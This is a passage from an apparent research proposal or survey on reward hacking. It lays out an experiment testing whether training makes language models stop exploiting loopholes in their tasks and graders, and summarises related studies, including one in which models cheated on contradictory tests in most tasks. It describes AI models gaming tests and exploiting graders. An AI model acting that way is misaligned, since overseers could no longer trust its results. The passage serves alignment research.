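6. **Test.** Measure exploitation on new tasks with the reserved kinds of loophole, both with and without a request to look for exploits. The comparison would distinguish a model that leaves loopholes alone from one that can't find them.

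The experimenter would need a separate baseline for every kind of loophole. Roth and colleagues also tested four of their models on two other benchmarks. All four cheated in 78% to 100% of tasks on the benchmark whose tests contradicted the instructions, but in at most 2% of tasks on the other. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the planted files and least often on the contradictory tests.

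With the correct reward, the main comparison has four informative outcomes:

| Exploitation of reserved loopholes after training | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Lower with regret-based selection than with random selection | Amplifying rare loophole levels helps honesty generalize beyond Θ |
| Equally low with both | Experience with loopholes helps, but selecting by regret adds nothing |
| Unchanged, while exploitation of the training kinds falls | The model has learned only which exploits don't pay |
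| Higher than before training | Training has shifted the habit to other kinds of loophole |

No published study appears to have run this experiment, though several have tested parts of it. *SimHack* (2026) predicted when different orderings of the training tasks would lead to hacking. It selected orderings using those predictions rather than regret, and the selected orderings did delay hacking in real training. In the adversarial auditing experiment by Beigi and colleagues, the adversary looked for answers that fool a fixed reward model and did not choose tasks. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) repaired graders after models had exploited them, but did not change the models.

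EleutherAI reserved half of its kinds of loophole for testing, but it trained models to exploit the other half, not to resist them. The study by Ward and colleagues is probably the closest. It penalized one kind of exploit and measured others, but those others still earned reward and the tasks did not adapt to the model. Roth and colleagues suggest using their environments in training as future work. Those environments already supply loopholes that a program can detect, which are the most laborious part of the experiment to create.
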